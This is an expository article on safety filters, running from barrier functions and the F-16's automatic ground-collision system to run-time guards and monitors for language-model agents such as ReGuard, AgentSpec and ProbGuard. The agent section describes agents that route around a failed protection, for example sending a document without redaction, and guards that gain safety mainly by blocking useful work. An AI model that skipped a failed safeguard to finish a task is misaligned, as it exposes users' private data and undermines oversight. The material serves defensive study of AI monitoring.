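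Training the monitor and the fallback together reduces the mismatch between them but doesn't remove it. ReGuard's monitor rejected only 56% of the proposed actions after which its fallback failed. It almost never rejected an action from which the fallback could recover, and its scores agreed closely with those of the near-ideal filter. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the learned value overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. Such a filter gives the task policy a lot of freedom, but it permits some actions that the fallback cannot make safe. Designers can detect this problem only by running the fallback from states that the monitor has approved.

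## Choosing how and when to intervene

Safety filters can respond to a risky action in different ways, even when their monitors give it the same score. A filter can wait until the last moment and then take over completely, or it can start earlier and change the command slightly. Two filters with the same value function and fallback policy can therefore feel very different to the person at the controls.

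Suppose the car from the braking example is again travelling at 30 m/s, 75 m from the queue, with 18.75 m of spare distance, and its driving software keeps issuing commands to hold that speed. A switch based on the value function permits the first command, then rejects the second and brakes at the full 8 m/s².

A predictive filter gets its score by simulating the fallback forward instead of looking up a stored value. It otherwise makes the same decisions, and it can still respond to a bad score by switching to the fallback.

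A control barrier function limits how fast the spare distance may shrink. With a rate constant of 1 per second, the car may at first lose up to 18.75 m of spare distance per second. At constant speed it would lose 30 m per second, so the filter immediately starts braking at 3 m/s². If the filter can adjust the brakes continuously, braking builds to about 7.4 m/s² and eases off just before the car stops.

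| Scheme | Test for each command | Braking in this example | What the designer must supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a value function | Could the best fallback still avoid failure afterwards? | None for half a second, then 8 m/s² | A value for every state | Abrupt takeover |
| Forward simulation | Would the prepared fallback still avoid failure afterwards? | None for half a second, then 8 m/s² | A fallback and a model fast enough to simulate it | Ignores escapes nobody prepared |
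| Control barrier function | Does the score fall slowly enough? | From 3 m/s² up to about 7.4 m/s² | A valid barrier function | Intervenes before it has to |

### The barrier condition

Let h be the barrier function, which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits a command u if

rate of change of h ≥ −κh,

where κ is the rate constant. Among the commands that pass, the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's proposal:

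minimise (u − u_task)², subject to the rate of change of h under u being at least −κh.

In many machines the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes the constraint linear in u. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and a controller can solve a small one at every step.

Suppose a computer directly controls a robot's velocity and commands it to move toward a wall at 3 m/s. The barrier function is the distance d to the wall, which falls at the robot's speed u, so the condition becomes u ≤ κd. The solution of the quadratic program is the smaller of 3 m/s and κd.

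| Distance to the wall | κ = 0.5 per second | κ = 1 per second | κ = 4 per second | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

With a rate constant of 1 per second, the filter does not intervene until the robot is 3 m from the wall. The robot is 1.1 m away one second later and 0.41 m away after two seconds. It keeps getting closer but never reaches the wall. The switch lets the robot reach the wall at full speed after one second and then stops it there, which is possible only because this idealised robot can change its velocity instantly.

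The barrier filter is gentler than the switch but slower. Starting 3 m from the wall, the robot takes 3.4 seconds to come within 10 cm of it under the barrier filter, and just under one second under the switch. This delay makes the barrier filter conservative for a robot that has to work close to walls. A larger κ shortens the delay, and as κ grows the barrier filter behaves more like the switch.

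The computer's update rate limits how large κ can be. With κ = 4, a robot 0.5 m from the wall may drive at 2 m/s, so if it gets a new command every half second, it would hit the wall before the next one. Designers of digital controllers therefore require the value after each step to be at least (1 − α) times the value before it, where 0 < α ≤ 1. The value then cannot become negative from one command to the next.

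The filter also changes only the unsafe part of the command. If the robot is 2 m from the wall, approaching it at 3 m/s and moving along it at 1 m/s, the filter cuts the approach speed to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A switch whose fallback is to stop would halt both movements.

Distance alone doesn't work as a barrier function for the car, because a car can't change its speed instantly. The gap shrinks at the current speed whatever acceleration the driving software commands, so the condition doesn't limit the acceleration. The condition first fails 30 m from the queue, when the car needs 56.25 m to stop. The spare distance works because it depends on speed and full braking always keeps it from falling. A barrier function written by hand often covers only part of the safe set, but the safety value function can also serve as one and covers the whole set.

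### A fighter jet that simulates its own recovery

The US Air Force uses forward simulation to override human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, steers an undamaged aircraft away from the ground when the pilot has lost consciousness, become disoriented or failed to notice the danger. Skoog's 2009 NASA slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describe how the F-16 version works.

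1. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the autopilot began a recovery now. The prediction starts with a short delay, during which the aircraft continues its present motion. The aircraft then rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs away. The calculation takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.
2. The system scans a digital map of the terrain ahead. It divides the scanned area by distance and keeps only the highest point in each division, which turns the landscape into a two-dimensional profile.
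3. It compares the predicted path with the profile. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot begins the recovery at the instant the two touch, and continues the pull until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. The pilot then gets control back.

Here the pilot is the task policy and the roll and climb are the fallback. Because the profile keeps only the highest points, a peak to one side of the flight path counts as if it were directly ahead. This allows for errors in the predicted path, but scanning a wider area makes an unnecessary recovery more likely when a pilot deliberately flies along a valley.

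Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. Less than four seconds before impact, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. A warning could not have saved him because he was unable to respond.

The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements. The first requirement is to do no harm, so the system may not put the aircraft out of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second is not to impede the pilot, who must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without triggering an automatic recovery. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, an engineering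 article on the system, likewise ranks avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft.

Pilots will turn off a ground collision avoidance system if it keeps interfering with normal flying, and it then protects nobody, as the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the introduction to an open-source version, explains. Needless recoveries can also distract or disorient a pilot and so create the danger that the system is supposed to prevent. Limiting interference therefore serves safety, and giving it priority is compatible with treating safety as a constraint, as Bajcsy and Fisac define it, that convenience should never outweigh.

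Because of the ranking, the system is also designed to do nothing in some situations. If it can't verify the readings from its orientation sensors, for example, it disables itself, because a recovery based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. This design means the system causes almost no crashes, but it also fails to prevent some that it might have prevented.

Flight testers had to check that recoveries started late enough to avoid unneeded interventions but early enough to work. Skoog measured this by available reaction time, which is how much longer a recovery could have been delayed before it became impossible. Time is a better measure than height because 300 m is plenty in level flight but very little in a steep dive. The plan was to begin test runs with at least four seconds of available reaction time and reduce this in stages to no less than 1.5 seconds. According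 to Airman Magazine, the tests ended in 2010 after 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents. The saves are few, but in each one the filter acted and a person survived, which is stronger evidence than any simulation. The system went into the F-35 in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports continuing work to expand and upgrade it.

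One recovery manoeuvre is enough for a fighter because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. Slower aircraft climb less well but can turn tightly, so their systems simulate at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The filter can leave the pilot alone as long as any of them still works. Adding fallback manoeuvres therefore reduces unnecessary interventions as well as crashes, but requires more computation.

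### Eighty-three drivers and two filters

In *Safety with Agency*, researchers from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute compared how people respond to a barrier filter and a last-moment switch in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. The simulator's equations of motion aren't available, so an ordinary barrier filter couldn't calculate how a command changes the barrier function.

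The researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a network that estimates an action value, Q(s, a). This is the smallest margin that will occur if the car takes action a in state s and acts as safely as possible from then on. The highest action value in a state is its safety value V(s). The filter chooses the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ cV(s),

where c is at least 0 and less than 1. They set c to 0.7, so in a state with a value of 10 m the filter accepts only commands with an action value of at least 7 m. The fallback's own command has an action value of 10 m, so at least one command always passes. As long as V(s) starts at zero or above, it can shrink towards zero but never fall below it. This reasoning holds for exact values, and the researchers claim no formal guarantee for the learned ones.

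At c = 0, the filter intervenes only if a command would make failure unavoidable. Higher settings make it act earlier. When the researchers tested ten settings of c with an automated race driver, higher settings made the driving smoother but changed the driver's commands more. They considered 0.7 the best compromise. Even at this setting, the value could fall by about two-thirds in a tenth of a second because the filter acted 30 times a second. Drivers could therefore get close to the limit quickly.

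The margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever was smaller. Training took over three weeks on one computer, largely because the simulator runs only in real time. A car that starts from a standstill is in little danger, so the researchers first brought it up to speed and then put it in danger, for instance by keeping the throttle fully open.

They also had to restrict the search for the closest safe command. When the filter searched every combination of steering, throttle and brake, its safety record was unsatisfactory. Such a search can easily find a command that passes only because the network overestimates its safety. The final filter tries 2,000 blends of the driver's command and the fallback's, and picks the passing blend closest to the driver's command. This is the smallest change towards the fallback's command that passes, but not necessarily the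 smallest overall.

The 83 participants formed three groups with similar driving experience, 29 with the barrier filter, 29 with the switch and 25 with no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their group's condition, then another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, everyone was told they might receive AI assistance, so the group without a filter also served as a placebo group. Arrows on the screen showed how a filter was changing the driver's commands.

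| Measure in the middle session | Barrier compared with switch | Barrier compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Less often, not significant | Significantly less often |
| Collisions with the other car | Fewer, not significant | Fewer, not significant |
| All failures | Fewer, not significant | Significantly fewer |
| Reported sense of control | Significantly stronger | Weaker, not significant |
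| Jerk, the abruptness of changes in acceleration | Significantly lower | No significant difference |
| Reported smoothness | Significantly better | Worse, not significant |
| Reported satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The barrier filter kept failures close to zero, but the study doesn't establish that it was safer than the switch. Its advantage was in how the driving felt. Both filters used the same learned values, so this difference came from how they intervened.

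The barrier filter intervened during 30.3% of driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switch, but it changed the driver's input by less. Its average change was 0.184, compared with 0.305 for the switch, on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1. Drivers felt more in control with the barrier filter. Those with the switch reported less control and less smoothness than in their first session.

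The comparison with unassisted driving is weaker. The unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, but because the differences were not significant, the researchers conclude that the barrier filter compromised neither. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss. The participants sat in a rig that didn't move, so they saw abrupt corrections without feeling them. In a real car, the barrier filter's advantage over the switch would probably be larger.

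The filter may have done little to prevent collisions because the training never included an opponent that was trying to cause one. The researchers deliberately left this out because a hostile driver can always swerve into the car alongside, so a filter that allowed for such a driver would make overtaking impossible. The researchers also suspect that the unassisted drivers' collisions were undercounted, since many of these drivers overtook too fast and left the track.

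Participants rated the barrier filter as significantly more trustworthy and competent than the placebo group rated its imaginary assistant. Ratings of the switch fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. Drivers found the switch less predictable than the placebo, but they answered the two questions about predictability so inconsistently that this result is weak evidence.

After the filters were turned off, both assisted groups drove slower final laps than they had with help, while the unassisted group continued to improve. The differences were not significant, but the pattern is consistent with drivers relying on the filter to find the braking point. If so, a smooth filter could be harder to learn from, because drivers can more easily mistake its corrections for their own.

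### Chattering, jolts and nuisances

A badly chosen scheme can keep a machine out of the failure set and still be unusable. One symptom is chattering, in which control alternates rapidly between the task policy and the fallback. Suppose the robot near the wall gets a new command ten times a second, and its fallback is to back away at 1 m/s. At 0.35 m from the wall, the switch permits a step forward at 3 m/s, which leaves the robot at 0.05 m. Another forward step would hit the wall, so the fallback backs the robot away for three steps, to 0.35 m. The switch then permits the forward step again, and the cycle repeats every 0.4 seconds without the robot touching the wall or getting anything done.

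A designer can stop this by keeping the fallback in control until the score is well above zero, but each intervention then lasts longer. Auto GCAS similarly completes the climb before handing back control. A barrier filter avoids the problem in this example by slowing the robot smoothly as it approaches, though it can still produce jittery commands if a learned value function has errors that change sharply from one state to the next.

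A switch typically corrects late and violently, because by the time it acts, only the strongest response may still work. The fallback also ignores what the person was doing, so a driver who is already braking and turning into a corner may suddenly get a different steering angle and full brakes. In the racing study, the fallback's training didn't reward smoothness. An abrupt correction can itself be dangerous, and one aim of the Auto GCAS flight tests was to check that recoveries stayed within what a pilot's body can withstand.

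Nuisance interventions can come from a conservative monitor, a barrier with a small rate constant or a fallback less capable than the person. Counting prevented accidents doesn't reveal them, so evaluators need a second measure. An evaluation sponsored by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, measured protection and nuisance separately for a NASA-designed light-aircraft system. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) aims to prevent collisions without nuisance interventions, using a barrier filter instead of a simulated recovery.

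All three faults can make users lose trust in a filter, even when it works. *Safety with Agency* gives the example of lane-keeping systems that reduce lane departures but can bounce a car from one lane marking to the other. Some drivers lose confidence and switch them off. Too much trust is also a risk, since people who trust a filter completely may drive closer to the limit, much as drivers learn to take advantage of a car that always yields.

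The right scheme depends on what the person is doing when the filter acts. A racing driver is alert and spends whole laps near the car's limit, so frequent small corrections are better than occasional takeovers. A fighter pilot may deliberately fly close to the ground for long periods, and early corrections would be a constant nuisance. In the emergencies Auto GCAS was built for, the pilot may be unconscious, and staying close to the pilot's command has no value. A full takeover at the last moment therefore suits fighter aircraft better.

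Small corrections also require commands that can change by degrees. A filter can reduce a steering angle by a tenth, but it can't slightly adjust whether to make a purchase or delete a file. To correct actions like these, it has to choose different ones.

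## Filtering the actions of a language-model agent

ReGuard is a guardrail that scores another agent's proposed actions by where they will eventually lead and picks a replacement when the score is too low. It is a language model with 1 billion parameters, small by current standards. Pandya and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

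### From a text description to a safety score

In the driving test, a simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s along a track that is 60 m wide and has two round obstacles. Every half second, the agent must steer left, steer right or go straight. It gets only a description in words, not an image. In one description, the goal is 90 m down the track and the nearest obstacle is 26 m away, 33.7 degrees to the left. ReGuard receives the same text, splits it into about 370 tokens and represents each token as a vector of 1,024 numbers. This sequence of vectors is its latent state.

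A language model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Pandya and colleagues kept the logits but changed what they mean. After training, the logit for the answer "A" (steer right) estimates the smallest margin that will occur if the car now steers right and acts as safely as possible from then on.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model learned by trial and error in the simulator, so nobody had to label any text as safe or unsafe. After each action, the simulator supplied the true distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and the discounted recursion for the safety value carried this information back to earlier decisions.

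For driving, the researchers also built a goal into the guard, whose score is positive only if the car can reach the far end of the track without failing. The fallback can therefore drive the whole course by itself, but it is no longer purely a safety policy.

A Llama model can choose among 128,256 tokens, and trial and error over all of them is likely to produce gibberish. The usual remedy is to penalise the trained model for departing from the original, but that would shift the scores so that zero no longer marked the boundary between safe and unsafe. Instead, the researchers restricted the guard at each step to the tokens that together make up 90% of the original model's probability.

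At run time, ReGuard looks up its score for the agent's proposed action. If the score is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes the action with the highest score. Because ReGuard needs only the description and the proposed action, the same trained guard can protect different agents without access to their weights.

A replacement that consists of a whole sentence needs one more step, because the safest tokens don't necessarily form good English. ReGuard then adds the two models' scores for each token:

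blended score = original logit + β × safety score.

The original model's logits are typically 20 to 30 and the safety scores about 0.5 to 1, so the researchers set β to 38 to bring them to a similar scale. Suppose one word has a logit of 25 and a safety score of 0.50, and another has 23 and 0.60. The original model would choose the first word about seven times as often as the second. The blended scores are 44.0 and 45.8, which makes the second word about six times as likely as the first. The researchers used blending only when ReGuard wrote advice. In the driving test, where the answer is a single letter, ReGuard took the letter with the highest score.

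### Driving with a text-only guard

Pandya and colleagues first let each policy steer the car for the whole course. They compared ReGuard with a filter that received the car's true position and heading, and with general-purpose language models not specially trained for the task.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
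| Llama 1B trained on a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The filter with the true state still failed in 13.2% of runs, probably in part because failure was unavoidable from some starting positions. ReGuard came fairly close to that result using only text, but learning from text took 66 hours on one graphics card, compared with one hour for the filter with the true state.

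The third row of the table shows the value of training on outcomes. The researchers fine-tuned the same small model on another language model's judgments of whether each action would keep the car safe. When they replaced this judge with one that had access to the true-state filter's choices, success rose from 44.4% to 81.9%. A small model can therefore learn to drive from judgments of single actions if they are accurate, but general-purpose models judged the actions poorly. ReGuard needs no judge because it trains on outcomes measured in the simulator.

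GPT-5's result is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform, because GPT-5 is an older model and the researchers kept its reasoning to a minimum. More reasoning might have helped, but a car that needs a command every half second leaves little time for it.

As a monitor, ReGuard rejected only 56% of unrecoverable actions (a true-negative rate of 0.56) because it overestimates its own ability to recover. GPT-5 rejected 92%, but it did so by rejecting nearly every action, including 94% of those after which a good fallback could still have saved the car. ReGuard wrongly rejected 1% of such recoverable actions.

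### Why blocking and looking one step ahead did worse

In a second driving test, ReGuard filtered the actions of three Llama models of increasing size. The researchers trained it with the 1-billion-parameter model and did not retrain it for the larger ones. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels a language model's output as safe or unsafe. LlamaGuard had never been trained on driving, so they built an equivalent from the same 1-billion-parameter model and 200,000 examples, each labelled by whether the next state was a failure.

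ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it responded to danger by refusing the command, which ended the simulation before the crash. Its success rate was no higher than with no guard at all. A real car would have kept moving after the refusal, so comparing failure rates alone would have wrongly made LlamaGuard look best.

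Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard hardly helped, because the handover came too late. The car in the test travels 5 m between decisions. Its tightest turn has a radius of 12 m and the obstacles have a radius of 10 m, so if it is heading straight for the middle of an obstacle, it has to start turning at least 8.4 m from the edge to avoid a collision.

| Gap before the decision | Gap after going straight | Check for a collision in the next step | Can the car still turn away afterwards? |
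|---|---|---|---|
| 17 m | 12 m | Permit | Yes |
| 12 m | 7 m | Permit | No |
| 7 m | 2 m | Permit | No |
| 2 m | Collision | Reject | No |

The one-step check first rejects a command two decisions too late for even a perfect driver to recover. A monitor trained on eventual outcomes should reject the command at 12 m, when turning would still work.

### Eight shopping carts and a simulated driver

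The shopping test used a copy of a web shop. The agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing items. It received the page as 500 to 900 tokens of text, including the labels of buttons and links. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and GPT-4o did equally well with no special training. The small Llama model that ReGuard was built from succeeded with five.

A difference of two carts could easily be chance. The task also has a simple solution: a single line of code could remove the most expensive items first. The test shows that a small model can learn a multi-step constraint from the text of a web page, but it doesn't show that the training was worth 150 hours of computing. GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable general model may be a good enough fallback for familiar tasks. ReGuard also handled the carts itself, so the test didn't measure how well it filters another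 agent's purchases.

In the third test, ReGuard gave advice instead of steering, and another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the driver. Whenever the driver's intended action scored too low, ReGuard wrote a sentence of advice, and the driver then made the final choice. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed only advice that sounded urgent, and otherwise deliberately picked a different option from the one recommended.

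| Simulated driver | Failures alone | Failures with ReGuard | Successes alone | Successes with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 54.7% | 25.4% | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

With the first driver, failures fell by more than half. About a third of the avoided failures became runs where the car neither crashed nor reached the goal. The second driver still failed in most runs. ReGuard adapted its wording to this driver by stressing the danger and putting the recommended action in capitals.

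These figures overstate what ReGuard did on its own, because its prompt contained the correct steering command, which the filter computed from the true state. For the second driver, the prompt also said that only urgent advice would work. The test therefore measured whether ReGuard could persuade a driver, not whether it could find the safe action.

A related test separates the effect of training from the effect of this help. The adviser spoke at every step, and the researchers compared ReGuard with the original small model, giving both the same hints. With the first driver, who was cooperative, the original model reached 82.4% success and ReGuard 84.9%, so most of the benefit probably came from the supplied answer. Training mattered more with the second driver, who was harder to persuade. There, the original model reached 42.9% and ReGuard 53.3%. A simulated driver following a fixed instruction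 is also a poor guide to how people respond to a machine that keeps advising them.

### What other agents' guards do after a rejection

There are several other kinds of run-time check for agents that use software tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules for particular actions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), earlier called Pro2Guard, uses recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to stay safe. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) also uses recorded runs, but computes a worst case. *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model as a world model to predict and describe in words the consequences of an action.

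| Check | Basis of the verdict | Does it predict? | Response to a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | Learned score of the eventual outcome | Yes | Supplies its own replacement |
| LlamaGuard, adapted to driving | Classifier for the next state | One step | Stops |
| AgentSpec | Rules written in advance | No | Stops, asks the user, asks the model to reconsider, or runs a prepared action |
| ProbGuard | Frequencies in recorded runs | Yes | Stops or warns the agent |
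| Baheri and Wei | Worst case consistent with recorded runs | Yes | Asks for another action, then halts |
| SafePred | A language model's forecast | Yes | Asks the agent to revise its action or plan |

When most of these systems reject an action, they leave the agent that proposed it to find a safe alternative, so they depend on the agent's competence. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that in nearly 85% of interventions, the tested agents failed to find one and either looped or stalled until they ran out of turns. The checking models, which had 20 billion parameters or more, were competent at spotting violations, so the problem was the agents' inability to recover after a rejection.

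An agent that finds another way to complete its task may leave out a protection. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studies agents that replan after a protective service fails, with no attacker involved. For example, if the tool that removes personal details from a document is unavailable, an agent might send the document unedited. The replacement action therefore needs the same check as the original.

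### Rules written in advance

An AgentSpec rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, one rule requires an agent to ask the user before transferring money to anyone who is not a family member. Another stops a household robot from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. The rules are easy to read and take milliseconds to check.

With the rules switched on, a simulated household robot carried out no instructions in ten hazardous categories, compared with up to 79% of the instructions in a category without them. Its completion rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the rules were written from descriptions of the same risks used in the test, so the result shows that the rule language can express such rules and is weaker evidence about hazards that nobody anticipated. Household rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote from examples covered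 about 71% of the hazards in new cases.

For an agent that writes and runs code, the filter referred flagged programs to a person. Its rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and most of the other 89 did not contain the flaw requested in the test. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. Safety therefore depends on the inspector as well as the rules, and someone who has to approve many harmless programs may stop reading them carefully.

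AgentSpec can also run a prepared action as a fallback. In its driving tests, a rule increased the following distance when another vehicle came within 10 m. However, AgentSpec does not compute whether the prepared action will still work in the current state. Whoever writes the rule must work out how early to trigger it, which a safety value function would calculate.

### Forecasts from recorded runs

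ProbGuard first reduces the situation to a few yes-or-no facts. For a robot cooking dinner, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. ProbGuard then counts how often each combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the stove was off and the robot was in the kitchen 184 times, and the robot turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability is 16.8%. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of never reaching the unsafe combination, and it intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

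| Response in the household test | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The two cases at a threshold of 0.9 use the same monitor, so the comparison shows the effect of the response alone. Stopping the robot prevented more unsafe runs, but the robot then finished only one task in ten. Warning the agent kept most of the usefulness and still removed about two-thirds of the unsafe runs. The agent in this test, GPT-4o-mini, could evidently often recover once the warning identified the danger. In a real kitchen, stopping can also leave a hazard in place, such as a lit stove when the robot halts in the hallway.

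Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun also tested the monitor on a driving simulator. With a threshold of 0.7, it gave warnings up to 38.7 seconds before a violation, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before a violation. The safe runs covered only six kinds of scenario.

ProbGuard estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe if it keeps behaving as it did in the recordings, while ReGuard's score estimates whether a fallback could still keep it safe. A careless agent that is far from danger therefore gets a low probability from ProbGuard and a high score from ReGuard. ProbGuard's estimates also depend on the recorded agent, so a developer who installs a new model may need to record new runs.

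Baheri and Wei remove this dependence by treating the agent as the adversary. Their filter permits a set of tool calls in each state, and they calculate the chance of irreversible harm within the task by assuming that the agent always picks the most dangerous call in the set. If this worst-case chance is low enough, the result holds for every agent behind the filter, so developers can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

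The filter also accounts for harm that never appears in the recordings. For each call, an engineer lists every state that could follow, and the calculation considers all probabilities compatible with the data. Suppose a call has three possible results, one of them harmful, in a system with 100 combinations of state and call. If the harmful result never occurred in 1,000 recorded uses, the upper bound on its probability is still about 6.9%, at 95% confidence across all 100 combinations together. With 100,000 recorded uses, the bound falls to about 0.7%. The filter therefore needs many recordings to establish that a call is low-risk, even when none of them shows harm.

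The filter had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 test episodes with seven controllers, six of them built on openly available language models. When it rejected a language model's call, it requested another, and it halted after four rejections in a row. The method assumes that halting is always possible and safe. It therefore suits an agent that deletes files or sends payments, where the harm comes from acting, but not a car heading for an obstacle. It also fails if the engineer's list of possible results is incomplete.

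### World-model guards on 2026 models

A guard that uses a language model to predict an action's consequences needs neither recordings nor a list of outcomes. In *SafePred*'s tests on agents that operate a computer, the guard raised policy compliance on tasks with long-term risks from 93.2% to 100%, and task success from 22.7% to 35.0%. A generic defence also reached 100% compliance, but with a success rate of only 2.3%, so the predictions helped mainly by letting the agent complete more tasks.

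Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the general approach on four newer models. In one condition the agents worked without forecasts, and in another they could request a forecast and ignore it. In the strictest condition, a guard checked proposed actions, blocked those with a bad forecast and prompted the agent to try again. The table compares results from the strictest condition with those from the condition without forecasts. Scores for office-style software tasks run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of household runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

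| Agent | Safety score, software tasks | Completion score, software tasks | Safe successes, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guard made all four agents safer in software tasks, but it helped only Gemini in household tasks. The strictest guard raised average token use per software task from about 135,000 to 850,000. *DreamGuard* (2026) criticises such look-ahead by language models as inefficient and proposes a more efficient world model for the same purpose.

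Optional forecasts did little to improve safety. In software tasks, agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the new action was often no safer. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one. Some recorded runs suggest that agents treated a favourable forecast as reassurance and went ahead without further checks.

Zhao and colleagues also evaluated the forecasts and found that accuracy was misleading. If 95 of 100 actions are harmless, a predictor that labels every action harmless is 95% accurate but detects no danger. Several models had respectable accuracy but missed many risky actions, and detection often dropped sharply after the first step, even though the purpose of a predictive guard is to catch danger in those later steps.

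In one experiment, researchers altered the forecasts that Qwen3.5-27B received. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Inverting the forecasts gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so part of a guard's apparent benefit may come from obstructing the agent.

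The researchers also replaced the language model's forecast with the real result of running each action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with the forecasts. Knowing exactly what the next step would do did not protect the rest of the task, just as a one-step check did not save the simulated car. These results count against guards that forecast and then leave the agent to solve the problem. They don't show how a guard with its own trained fallback would perform, because Zhao and colleagues did not test ReGuard.

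### What it takes to put one into use

Developers can already attach some of these checks to working agents. AgentSpec and ProbGuard are open-source and connect to LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents. ProbGuard needed about 200 lines of code for the household robot and 250 for the car, and it adds less than 50 milliseconds to each of the household robot's decisions. For robots with known equations of motion, the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes systems that compute the states a language model's command could lead to and discard the command if any of them is unsafe.

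The evidence for the guards compared here comes from simulators, sandboxes and benchmark tasks. It includes no failure rate for agents doing real work, and no record of success in service like the fighter jets' record of aircraft saved. In its own tests, ReGuard protected only Llama models, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 appeared as competitors. A stronger agent will make fewer simple mistakes, but its remaining mistakes will occur in more complicated plans, which a guard with 1 billion parameters may be unable to follow.

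Building more guards like ReGuard requires a simulator that shows the eventual outcome of an agent's actions. This is harder to obtain than computing power, since each version of ReGuard took less than a week to train on one graphics card. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent lack such a simulator. A web shop or a file system is easy to simulate, but for an agent that negotiates a contract or answers a company's email, the simulator would have to include the people on the other side. Like most filters, each version of ReGuard also enforces only the limits it was trained to enforce.

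## Filtering text while it is being generated

When a language model generates text, each token is an action, and a filter can check it before anyone reads it. Researchers mostly test these filters on toxic or offensive text, because a classifier can provide the safety margin without a simulator.

### Writing as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for the next state. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, describe writing in these terms. The state x is the text so far, and each step adds a token:

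P = G(x), then draw a token t from P, then x′ = x followed by t.

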